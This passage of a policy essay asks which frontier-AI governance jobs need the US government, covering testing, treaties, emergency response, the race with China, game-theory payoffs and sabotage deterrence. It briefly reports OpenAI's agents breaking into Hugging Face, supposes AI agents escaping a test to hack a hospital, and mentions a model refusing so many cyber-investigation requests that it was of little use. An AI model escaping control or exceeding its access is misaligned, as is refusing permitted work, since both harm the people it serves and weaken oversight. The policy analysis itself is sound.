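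Companies might also abuse the protection by using safety meetings to divide up customers or keep out a new competitor, which antitrust law exists to prevent. A narrow agreement, with officials present and records kept, would reduce that risk.

Of the six functions, this one most clearly needs the United States, because the obstacle is American law. But Washington only has to give permission. Competition authorities in Europe and elsewhere might still object, so companies that operate worldwide could need their permission too.

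### Making and checking treaties

Companies can sign contracts with one another, but only states and the organizations they create can make treaties. A treaty on frontier AI would need domestic laws to implement it, because a promise by the United States does not by itself stop an American company from training a model.

Outsiders can do more about verification. In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to place earthquake sensors near the Soviet Union's main nuclear test site. While the two governments were still arguing about monitoring on the ground, scientists showed that it was practical. Private researchers could likewise develop devices that show how many AI chips a data centre is running, or what it is using them for.

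Satellites can spot a large data centre but can't show what its chips are computing, so inspectors would need to go inside. A private inspector has no right to enter a building in another country, so governments would have to agree to let inspectors in. Barnett and Scher, who want an international halt to frontier development, treat the monitoring of chips as unsolved. Whether the United States and China could verify an agreement is an even harder question.

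A treaty could restrain most of the leading AI companies only if the United States joined it, since most of them are American. Another country could lead the negotiations. Britain wants to put AI at the top of the agenda when it takes over the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027.

### Responding to an emergency

A company can shut down its own model, warn its customers and help repair the damage, but it cannot order a hospital to disconnect its computers, seize a criminal's servers or switch off a rival's model. The federal government, by contrast, forced Anthropic to suspend two of its models with a directive in June, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026).

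The need for coordination became clear on 22 October 2026, when governments and companies around the world took websites offline after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that much of the web depends on. The disruption temporarily took down 32 British government services. LBC's *Tech tycoons must not be allowed to ‘let rip’ with AI* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre worked with OpenAI, whose technology had found the flaws, to contain the fallout. Neither could easily have managed alone, because OpenAI knew about the flaws and the agency had the authority and contacts to get public services repaired.

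A similar problem arose in December, when American AI companies disclosed discoveries that affected the security of some encryption now in use. Three federal bodies, including the NSA, examined the findings with the companies and concluded that there was no immediate, widespread threat, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026). They did not name the affected systems. If a company had announced the discoveries alone, outsiders would have had less reason to believe its reassurance, and attackers might have learned where to look.

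Any capable state can lead the response on its own territory, as Britain did. The United States is hard to replace when the danger comes from an American data centre, because no foreign government can lawfully send anyone to switch it off.

### Can Washington do these jobs now?

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre (now officially the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence), is in poor shape. One director was hired and fired within days in April, the next resigned after a few months, and the head of its parent institute is standing in. By August, Congress was asking why the centre had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on AI systems. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News.

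AISI's budget is around $80 million. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the British government announced a further £120 million for it in October. Current staff numbers for AISI and CAISI are unclear. AISI had more than 30 technical researchers in May 2024, and the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025) calls its testing team the biggest of any government-backed AI body. The Associated Press describes CAISI as "tiny" and says people have been leaving.

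Neither body can force a company to hand over a model or delay a release. In June a House committee advanced a bill to give CAISI a basis in law and authorize its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). If enacted, the bill would make the center harder to abolish, though Congress would still have to appropriate the money.

CAISI has done some useful work in 2026. With AISI, it found that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, trailed the leading American closed models at hacking. It also worked with Scale AI, a private company, on a test of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that models usually answered even when they recognized the danger. The government got a new test, but Scale did much of the work.

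The White House may be taking over part of CAISI's role. In October it was planning to bring in three of the centre's senior officials, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. Officials who work closer to the president may get attention and money more easily, but they may also find it harder to publish a result that embarrasses him or a company he favours.

The wider government has much more expertise than CAISI but has trouble using it. Parts of the NSA lost access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 in June during a dispute between the government and the company (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute*). By May, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks, had lost about 1,000 people, a third of its workforce, and planned to hire just over 300. Emergency responders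 may also need models that the government does not control. Senator Gillibrand's office complains in its *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) that one frontier model refused so many requests that it was of little use for investigating cyberattacks.

Washington is therefore weak partly by choice. A president could use existing laws to approve a safety agreement or survey the companies within months. Rebuilding CAISI and CISA would take longer, because both need skilled people whom AI companies also want to hire.

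| Function | What private bodies can do | Which state does it need? | Can Washington do it now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing against secret knowledge | Most tests that use no secrets | Any state with the relevant secrets and access to the models | Partly. The NSA has the knowledge, but access is voluntary and CAISI is weak |
| Protecting model weights | Stop most criminals | For the best spies, the state where the weights are, usually the United States | Partly. Little is public about its help so far |
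| Compelling disclosure | Ask, or require it by contract | Any authority with a hold over the company, including the EU or California | Yes, in part, under existing law |
| Letting rivals coordinate | Share test methods and best practices | The United States, because its own law is the obstacle | Yes, if the president wants to |
| Making and verifying treaties | Develop ways to monitor chips | Several states, including the United States if most frontier companies are to be covered | It can negotiate, but verification is unsolved |
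| Responding to an emergency | Shut down their own models and help with repairs | Any capable state at home, and the United States for American data centres | Partly. CISA has lost many of its staff |

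## Why the United States, and why a democracy?

Several of the jobs that need a government need the American government in particular, mainly because the AI companies and their data centres are in the United States. People who want Washington in charge usually also argue that elected officials should make decisions this large and that democracies must reach advanced AI before autocracies do. These three arguments, from jurisdiction, legitimacy and strategic lead, have different premises, so a person can accept one and reject the others.

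### Jurisdiction

The argument from jurisdiction is that someone must be able to give frontier developers binding orders, and that the US government has this power over more of them than any other government.

Figures on investment and computing power support the claim about American reach. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, an annual survey of the field, put private AI investment in 2025 at about $286 billion in the United States and about $12 billion in China, though the Chinese figure leaves out much of what the state spends. Epoch AI, a research institute, found in 2025 that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the AI supercomputers Epoch could identify, and China about 15%. The survey covered only 10–20% of the world total, so the true shares could be quite different.

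The US government can restrict the supply of advanced chips even when they are made abroad. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon design most of these chips in the United States. TSMC makes nearly all of them in Taiwan, using machines from the Dutch company ASML. The US government claims authority over chips that foreign factories make with American software or equipment, and in 2020 it used that claim to stop TSMC from supplying Huawei, a Chinese company. Taiwan and the Netherlands could in principle cut off supplies too, but both depend on the United States for their defence and are unlikely to do so against its wishes.

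This shows that Washington can act, but it may not act well. For example, Biden's administration wrote worldwide limits on AI chip exports, and Trump's withdrew them in May 2025. American Global Strategies (2026), an advisory firm, approves of the withdrawal and thinks controls on general-purpose AI technology may no longer be useful. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, compares selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. At least one of these views is badly wrong, and Washington has the jurisdiction to act on either.

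American control also improves safety less if other countries are close behind. If the US government blocks an American model because it could help someone make a biological weapon, a Chinese model of similar ability may still appear within a year. Blocking the American model would then only delay the danger, though the extra months to prepare could be valuable.

### Legitimacy

The legitimacy argument starts from the fact that frontier AI puts people at risk without their consent. Voters can remove a president or a member of Congress, but not an AI company's chief executive. Even the company's own board may struggle to remove one. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and took him back within five days, after most of the staff threatened to leave.

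The companies accept this argument, at least in general terms. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that democratic governments must ultimately set the rules, and that no single laboratory should decide how fast AI advances. It also argues that the United States is particularly well placed to help shape global governance because its federal government has classified intelligence, weapons expertise and the ability to work with other states.

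But OpenAI's detailed proposals leave the most important decision, whether to release a model, with the company. CAISI would have to evaluate the most capable models before release and could recommend changes, but it could not block a model. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. OpenAI also wants Congress to override state laws on the same risks, which would take these decisions away from elected officials in California and New York. Under this plan the government would know more about frontier models, but the final decision would still belong to an executive whom voters cannot remove.

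Amodei argues in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the government should be able to block a model after outside testing, but only for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. He also wants protection against political favouritism, because he doubts that anyone can safely entrust AI entirely to governments or to companies.

The legitimacy argument has a larger gap because about 96% of the world's people live outside the United States and bear the risks of American AI without a vote in American elections. A president would lose few votes by allowing a danger that fell mainly on Indians or Nigerians. Kumari warns in *AI slow down* (2026) that countries outside the US-China contest could have less influence over the rules if the two powers treat AI mainly as a race.

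One reply is that no existing body represents the whole world. The United Nations Security Council, for example, gives vetoes to China and Russia, whose own citizens cannot vote out their leaders. People abroad may still be better off if American voters have some control over AI companies than if nobody does. That is a fair reason to prefer American oversight to none. It doesn't establish that Washington is entitled to decide for everyone, or that American oversight is better than an arrangement in which other countries have a say.

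### What Europe can already do

Europeans have a say through the European Union's AI Act, which applies to any company that puts a general-purpose AI model on the European market, wherever the company is based. The companies' duties began in August 2025. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce them. It can:

- demand documents and information from the developer
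- evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and ask for access to the model, including its source code
- tell a developer to correct a breach or reduce a serious risk
- tell a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model in the European market
- fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher

The act's strictest duties apply to models that pose what it calls systemic risk. It presumes a model poses this risk if training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's revoked order. Developers of these models must assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. They have until August 2027 to comply for models on the market before August 2025.

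On paper, these powers are stronger than CAISI's. A company with annual turnover of €50 billion could be fined €1.5 billion, and losing access to a market of about 450 million people could cost it much more. Most of the leading American developers have signed the EU's code of practice, which sets out one way to comply. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

Europe's leverage depends on companies wanting to sell there. In 2024 Meta decided not to offer its models that handle both images and text in the EU, citing uncertainty about regulation. The EU's AI Act also exempts military and national security uses. Even if the Commission forces a model off the European market, the model can keep running in the United States, and a pandemic started with its help would still reach Europe. Enforcement could also be expensive, because Trump has threatened tariffs on countries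 whose digital rules he thinks discriminate against American companies.

The EU can therefore largely substitute for the US government in regulating models sold in Europe. But it cannot stop a dangerous training run in the United States, so jurisdiction remains a good argument for an American role in stopping such runs.

### The case for a democratic lead

The best-known case for a lead is Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail*, an essay from 2024 by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. It goes roughly as follows:

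1. Superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. In the Gulf War of 1991, a coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost more than 3,000. Superintelligence could compress decades of such progress into a few years, so being a year or two ahead could be just as decisive, perhaps even against nuclear weapons.
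2. China can compete. It can make adequate chips and build power stations faster than the United States, and it can steal what it has not invented.
3. A long lead makes caution affordable. With two years in hand, the United States could stop for six months to check that its systems were safe. With two months in hand, it would have to rush.
4. Once the United States was clearly going to win, it would offer China a deal. China would get a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise of non-interference, and in return it would accept rules on safety and on the spread of dangerous AI.

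Aschenbrenner doubts that a treaty could work without such a lead, because either side could gain a huge advantage by breaking it. He wants an American national project to secure the lead.

Amodei's version gives other democracies a larger role. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he proposes a coalition whose members would share chips and chipmaking equipment and deny them to adversaries. They would also coordinate safety rules, defend one another and reject AI-powered repression. Less democratic countries could join later if they met the coalition's standards, and ideally the whole world would join.

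American officials tend to speak of a national lead in AI. Foreign Affairs' *The Real AI Race* quotes a Trump order on the need to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and Vance's promise to keep American AI the "gold standard worldwide". In May 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, cited the need to win the race to justify selling advanced chips to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, neither of which is a democracy. Amodei sees some danger in large data centres in such countries, because their governments could seize them. A policy can extend America's lead while also giving autocracies more power over AI.

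People who want a lead also disagree about what the government should do to get one. OpenAI and Amodei want tighter export controls, while American Global Strategies wants fewer controls, less regulation and more sales of American technology abroad. If American Global Strategies is right, the government may best help American companies win by interfering with them less.

### How large is the lead?

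The main published estimates differ partly because they measure different things:

| Estimate | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford AI Index, March 2026 | People's preferences between answers from the best American and Chinese models | 2.7% |
| Epoch, January 2026 | The best American and Chinese models since 2023, on an index that combines many tests | 7 months on average, with a range of 4 to 14 |
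| Epoch, October 2025 | The best models with public weights and the best models of any kind | About 3 months on average |
| Amodei, November 2026 | His own judgement of American and Chinese laboratories | Rarely more than 6 to 12 months |

Stanford's 2.7% is a difference in ratings like those used to rank chess players. At scores around 1,500, it equals about 40 points, meaning people prefer the American model's answer in roughly 56% of comparisons. Many models now answer everyday questions well, so this measure can miss a large difference in difficult work such as hacking or research. Epoch's index uses harder tests and converts the difference into time, which makes it more relevant to the argument about the American lead.

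Epoch's three-month figure is for open models, not Chinese models specifically. The best open models are now mostly Chinese, but in earlier years American ones such as Meta's Llama also counted, which probably shortened the average. Amodei's figure is the most recent, and Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) repeats it from his November essay. He has a commercial interest in the subject, though his estimate is close to Epoch's. All of these figures could omit unreleased models from companies on either side.

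None of the estimates comes near the two-year lead Aschenbrenner wants. If Chinese developers kept working at full speed, a six-month stop would use up half of a 12-month lead and all of a six-month one. The US lead in computing may be longer than its lead in models. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that China was several years behind in making frontier chips in quantity. The computing lead would matter more if progress came to depend on running millions of AI researchers at once.

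### What would a lead achieve?

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* identifies three ideas that became popular in Washington alongside the race argument after the release of ChatGPT: AGI was imminent, it would arrive suddenly, and whoever had it first would dominate permanently. A seven-month lead would settle the world's future only if all three were roughly true. If AGI is decades away, today's lead is weak evidence of who will get there first. If progress is gradual, the country in second place can keep catching up. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, questions the assumption of a permanent victory but accepts that the competition and the risks are real. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, argue that the contest isn't a race and isn't worth pursuing.

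Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that democracies need enough AI to defend themselves. But he questions how a small advantage in models would become military domination when factories, energy, minerals and alliances also matter. He also questions whether the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to make all of those irrelevant. Building such a system first would be no advantage if nobody could control it. Representative Greg Casar, who has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban superintelligence, worries about the same loss of control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

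The history of nuclear weapons also fits Aschenbrenner's plan less well than he suggests. The United States was the only country with the bomb from 1945 to 1949, but it could not use its monopoly to get the Soviet Union out of Eastern Europe. In 1946 it offered to place atomic energy under international control, on terms that would have let it keep its weapons until the controls were working, and the Soviet Union refused. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came in 1968, when both countries had large arsenals and a shared interest in keeping other countries from getting nuclear weapons. This history gives a reason to doubt that a country far behind will accept the leader's terms. It doesn't refute Aschenbrenner, because a superintelligence could be more decisive than a few dozen early atomic bombs.

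The United States also has to use its lead to proceed more cautiously, as Aschenbrenner and Amodei both intend. Trump has rejected a slowdown because he does not want to lose the lead over China. If officials always think the lead is too small to give any of it up, it reduces the risk of Chinese domination but provides no extra time to make AI safe. Seeking a larger lead may also make China race harder.

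A democratic coalition would also need its members to trust each other. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) argued that Trump's tariffs and treatment of traditional allies were endangering the victory over China that he wanted. In June 2026 Washington cut allies off from some American models, which gave them another reason to want their own.

### If American institutions weaken

V-Dem, a research project based in Sweden that rates political systems, downgraded the United States from a liberal democracy to an electoral democracy in its 2026 report. Elections in an electoral democracy are still meaningful, but courts, legislatures and civil liberties restrain the government less than in a liberal one. If this decline continued, the US government would keep its legal power over AI companies but have less right to use it on the public's behalf.

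People who still prefer American leadership can answer that the United States remains far more accountable than China. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner supports democracy because he does not know which values are right and wants a system that can correct its mistakes. The Democrats' victory in the midterm elections is evidence that the American system can still do this. But correction is slow compared with AI development. Trump keeps his executive powers until January 2029, while companies release new frontier models every few months.

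Amodei's support is conditional. In *The Adolescence of Technology* he ranks democracies competitive in AI as the second most serious threat of AI-enabled tyranny, after the Chinese Communist Party and ahead of AI companies. He notes that safeguards are already eroding in some democracies. He would still arm democracies, "carefully and within limits", because he sees no other way to resist autocracies. He would have them use AI for national defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic rivals.

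In his June essay, Amodei proposes writing some of these limits into law. He wants to ban the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons and stop the government from buying bulk data on Americans for mass surveillance. Anyone facing government action, such as a prosecution, would have a right to AI as capable as the government's. According to Freedom Bunker, startup founder Brivael Le Pogam complains that Amodei's November essay discusses how to align AI at length but never how to align the officials who would control it. That complaint overlooks the June proposals, though the government they would restrain would still have to enact them.

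The coalition has the same problem. Its members would have to reject AI-powered repression, but they could hardly expel the country that designs the chips and hosts the leading companies. If the United States broke the rule, the other members could protest, withhold chipmaking machines or build their own models. All of these would be easier if they had prepared in advance.

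## Would a US-led push start an arms race?

People who want Washington to take charge of frontier AI often compare the task to the Manhattan Project. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan panel that Congress created in 2000 to monitor the security effects of trade with China, made the same comparison in November 2024. The first of its 32 recommendations that year, as MeriTalk reported, was for Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commission meant systems that match or beat people in every intellectual field, which is closer to superintelligence than to most definitions of AGI. AI companies would do much of the work under long government contracts, and the Pentagon would give the project priority for scarce supplies.

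The commission argued that the United States and China were "neck and neck" in emerging technologies, according to The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*. That claim was about emerging technologies in general, and China can be level with the United States in batteries or drones without trying to build AGI. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change often shift the balance of power. If so, China has the same reason to want to be first, and an American crash programme would draw its attention to that reason.

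More recently the commission has concentrated on chips and data. In August 2026 it urged Congress to consider a national data strategy, partly because Chinese factories and robots produce data that could train industrial AI, according to Qazinform's *How China's data strategy could reshape the AI race*. The commission's *2026 Annual Report to Congress*, published on 18 November with 30 recommendations, focuses mainly on AI, chips and data security, according to Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026). The commission now thinks China is still well behind in computing power, mainly because of American export controls, according to UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI*. If that is right, there is less need for an emergency programme than "neck and neck" suggested.

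### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept the beliefs behind a race to superintelligence for the sake of argument and ask what else follows from them. There are two main beliefs:

1. The first state to build superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage. Its abilities must therefore improve very quickly, or rivals would keep up. It must also be able to defeat a nuclear deterrent, or rivals could still threaten to retaliate.
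2. Governments understand this, act rationally and care most about their own survival.

If both beliefs are true, an American project threatens China's survival, and China has as much reason to stop it as the United States has to start it. China could attack data centres or chip factories with hackers or conventional weapons and hope the war stayed small. It would have to act before the project was finished.

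Katzke and Futerman see three ways the United States could avoid this danger, none of them promising. China might not realize what superintelligence means, but then the United States would have no Chinese rival to race. The United States might hide the project, but its data centres, power use and researchers' movements would be hard to conceal. Or China might hold off because it expected to win, but then the race would be close and neither side would have time for safety. Good security could stop Chinese spies from stealing the research and helping China keep up, but it would also give China more reason to attack.

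The second danger is losing control of the AI. A system that can defeat any army is the worst kind to lose control of, and the very fast progress that would make it decisive would also leave little time to work out how to control it. The third danger is that whoever controlled such a system could dominate other Americans as easily as foreigners, so the United States might cease to be a democracy even if it won the race.

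Someone who expects AI to bring a moderate, gradual advantage can reject the first belief and avoid the trap, but also has little reason to want a crash programme. Katzke and Futerman's argument is therefore strongest against the people who most want to race.

It is less certain that a country with a reason to attack would actually do so. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, oppose racing too, but they find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear power over apparently harmless computing. Leaders may also dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Rendall and colleagues think war would become more likely if one side's AI were visibly improving itself very fast. A race could also make a crisis over Taiwan more dangerous, because so many advanced chips are made there.

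### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, think the threat of attack could keep the peace. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google and Alexandr Wang founded Scale AI. They expect any state that tries to dominate the world through AI to find its rivals sabotaging the project. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. The rivals could go through these steps, stopping as soon as one worked:

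1. Spy on the developer's messages, devices and buildings.
2. Secretly spoil the training, for example by corrupting data or making chips fail more often.
3. Openly hack the data centre or its power supply.
4. Bomb the data centre or the power station.
5. Attack or threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI.

A state would find it hard to protect its project. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that an underground data centre could take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and push the total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars. Insiders could still sabotage it. They therefore reject the commission's plan, arguing that satellites could easily see a giant government facility in the desert and that China would respond before it succeeded.

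Deterrence works only if a state recognizes a dangerous project in time. Such a project is harder to spot than a missile silo because satellite images don't show what a data centre is computing. A discovery that makes training cheaper might leave no trace outside the laboratory. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest inspections to separate dangerous projects from ordinary ones, but a state that fears a hidden project may not trust the inspections.

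The target also has to be able to tell sabotage from an ordinary failure. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training runs often go wrong for ordinary reasons, which helps saboteurs hide. But a government that mistakes sabotage for a bug will fix the problem and continue. It may also blame an ordinary bug on an innocent rival and retaliate. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI was slow to work out that they were responsible. A government trying to trace an attack through a rival's computers would find it harder.

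Even correctly aimed sabotage could lead to war. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) see promise in deterrence because it slows both sides down. But they warn that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking, missiles might be the only threat left, which would be dangerously unstable. A government might also refuse to carry out such a threat. As Hendrycks and colleagues note, American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, but they never did, and China tested its first bomb in 1964.

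If MAIM did work, the US government would have an important job that companies cannot do, because only a state has the spies, hackers and missiles needed to watch and threaten other states' projects. That job would not give the government a reason to own a superintelligence project, and MAIM would give it a strong reason not to start one.

### A game of racing and restraint

A simple game shows when two states would hold back. Suppose the United States and China each choose whether to race toward superintelligence, and that higher numbers mean better results:

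| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| The United States holds back | US 3, China 3 | US 0, China 4 |
| The United States races | US 4, China 0 | US 1, China 1 |

Whatever China does, the United States does better by racing. It gets 4 instead of 3 if China holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if China races. The same is true for China, so both race and get 1 each, although both would prefer that they both hold back and get 3 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a promise to hold back doesn't solve it on its own, because each side gains by breaking its promise.

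Now suppose that racing alone is worth only 2, because the racer may lose control of its AI or provoke an attack. The United States now prefers to hold back if it expects China to hold back, since 3 is better than 2. It still races if it expects China to race, since 1 is better than 0. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, and the outcome depends on what each side expects. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma and think it describes the real situation.

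The numbers also show how much trust each side needs. Let p be the probability that the other side holds back. Holding back is then worth 3p on average, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), which is 1 + p. Holding back is better if p is above one half. More generally, if racing alone pays r, each side must be more than 1/(4 − r) sure of the other:

| Payoff from racing alone | Confidence that the other side is holding back |
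|---|---|
| 1 | More than 33% |
| 2 | More than 50% |
| 2.5 | More than 67% |
| 3 or more | Even certainty gives no reason to hold back |

So verification doesn't have to be perfect if racing is dangerous enough. If racing alone is worth 3 or more, inspections help only when cheating brings a penalty, such as sanctions or sabotage.

The chance of disaster needed to turn the first game into the second depends on how much worse a disaster would be than falling behind. Suppose winning alone is worth 4 and falling behind is worth 0. If a disaster is no worse for the racer than falling behind, a 25% chance of one brings the racer's average payoff down to 3. If a disaster is worth −16, a 5% chance is enough. Two governments that agree on the chance of disaster can therefore be playing different games because one of them fears defeat almost as much as extinction.

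*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) presents a more detailed model, in which racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and the states may differ in ability. The temptation to race is greatest when the two states are nearly level, so restraint would be harder if the American lead is only a few months. A state that is ahead may also pause while the one behind races to overtake it, so mutual restraint can fail even if the leader wants it. A smaller prize for winning and greater uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence both make a pause easier to sustain.

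Roussel and colleagues think the room for a pause is limited today but growing, because more people fear losing control of AI. Two of them are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence until it is safe. The group's evidence includes polls of Americans, which are a weak indication of what leaders in Beijing believe.

Several disputed facts decide which game the two countries are really in:

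- **The value of winning.** The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear weapons even from a superintelligence, according to Rendall and colleagues. If he is right, winning is worth much less.
- **The risk of losing control.** Roussel and colleagues cite a survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers in which between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of a disaster on the scale of human extinction. This measures opinion, since nobody has experience of superintelligence.
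- **The risk of attack.** Racing alone pays less if a rival is willing and able to sabotage the racer.
- **What each side can see.** If neither can check on the other, both may race even when they would prefer not to.

Leaders will act on their beliefs about these things, whether or not those beliefs are true. Katzke and Futerman imagine an American government that sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not. It thinks the two outcomes would be equally bad, so it takes the smaller risk and races. If inspections convinced it that the chance of a Chinese superintelligence was only 5%, it would hold back.

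### Can a push lead to a bargain?

Aschenbrenner replies that a lead would let the United States slow down near the end, make its AI safe and offer China a deal. Rendall and colleagues object that he assumes China would let the United States finish. They add that the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would have the right goals.

But building a weapon has sometimes helped to produce an agreement. In 1979 NATO decided to station new nuclear missiles in Europe while offering to negotiate about Soviet ones. The missiles began to arrive in 1983, and the Soviet Union walked out of the talks. Four years later the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned this whole class of missile. The missiles were only part of the reason, since much else had changed by then, including the Soviet leader. The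 strategy also took eight years, which included one of the most dangerous periods of the Cold War. With AI, both sides might have much less time, and an American superintelligence would be harder to dismantle than a missile.

A better argument for a government role is that only a government can make a treaty with China and bind its own companies to it. But the US could bind them with a licensing law and doesn't need its own superintelligence project. Licensing would threaten China far less than a project whose stated aim was to dominate it.

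The fear of an arms race therefore counts mostly against the claim that the US government must lead or own frontier AI development. It is less clear how much a government project would add to the race that companies are already running. Hendrycks and colleagues describe several existing corporate efforts as "AI Manhattan Projects". The Chinese government might not care whether a US company or a US agency is building the same thing, but it would probably care if the Pentagon ran the work in secret and the president announced that the purpose was military supremacy.

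### What China says and does

China's government presents itself as a supporter of international rules. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 called for AI to remain under human control and opposed forming exclusive groups to hold back other countries' AI. In November 2024, Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that people, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. At home, China's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 focuses on spreading AI through factories, public services and the rest of the economy.

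Rendall and colleagues conclude from the public evidence that China doesn't yet appear to be racing to superintelligence. They see less secrecy and weaker controls on technology than in the nuclear arms race. They also quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who thinks "US-associated actors" almost entirely created the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence and lasting dominance. Some of those people work for technology companies that benefit from it. American policy hasn't been consistent with an all-out race either, since the US government has allowed Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

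Some evidence points the other way. In 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a plan to work toward superintelligence, with investments of more than $53 billion. The commission's 2026 report describes the Chinese military as actively seeking Nvidia's most advanced chips, according to UA.News. A company's ambitions are not government policy, and an army can want chips for drones or code-breaking. But China could also have a secret programme and still make much the same public statements.

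On balance, the evidence suggests that China wants to compete in AI but has not committed to reaching superintelligence first. An American project could change that. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if it believes the United States is racing.

### The new channel to Beijing

Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) reproduces the two governments' descriptions, which are nearly identical except that the US called the talks the "Super Intelligence" dialogue and China called them the "AI" dialogue. The next meeting was due by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

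In November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described the dialogue as already under way. He expected the two sides to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping people in charge of the technology, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, says Bessent's "SI" means superintelligence, although the US government now uses the term for all AI. It is unclear whether the November meeting took place.

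The channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American company's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, a quick call from Washington could persuade Beijing that the attack was an accident. Paul Triolo, an adviser on Chinese technology policy, suggests that an agent's unauthorized access to computers in either country could trigger a warning, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. He adds that both governments would first have to make their large AI companies report serious incidents. The United States has no general federal law requiring such reports, so Washington might learn about an escaped agent too late to warn Beijing.

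A warning system also falls far short of an agreement to slow down. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the September results may be close to the most the two countries can manage now, VOA reports. China is reluctant to accept limits because it is near enough to the United States to think it can catch up. Joint work on safety may be easier. Rendall and colleagues favour it because it would make whichever country built superintelligence first more likely to know how to control it.

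### Could each side check the other?

Katzke and Futerman are optimistic that a ban on superintelligence could be verified. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman found that arms control often fails because inspections that reveal enough to prove compliance also reveal military secrets. Katzke and Futerman think such a ban could avoid much of this problem. Building superintelligence would require enormous data centres that satellites can see, and countries could keep their military AI in other buildings. Whistleblowers, auditors and devices on the chips could provide further evidence.

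But a superintelligence project is harder to tell from ordinary business than they suggest. Companies use similar chips, and sometimes the same buildings, to train models and to serve customers. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, American inspectors could stand outside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and check what came out. Inspectors outside a data centre could miss a trained model, because it can be sent out over a cable.

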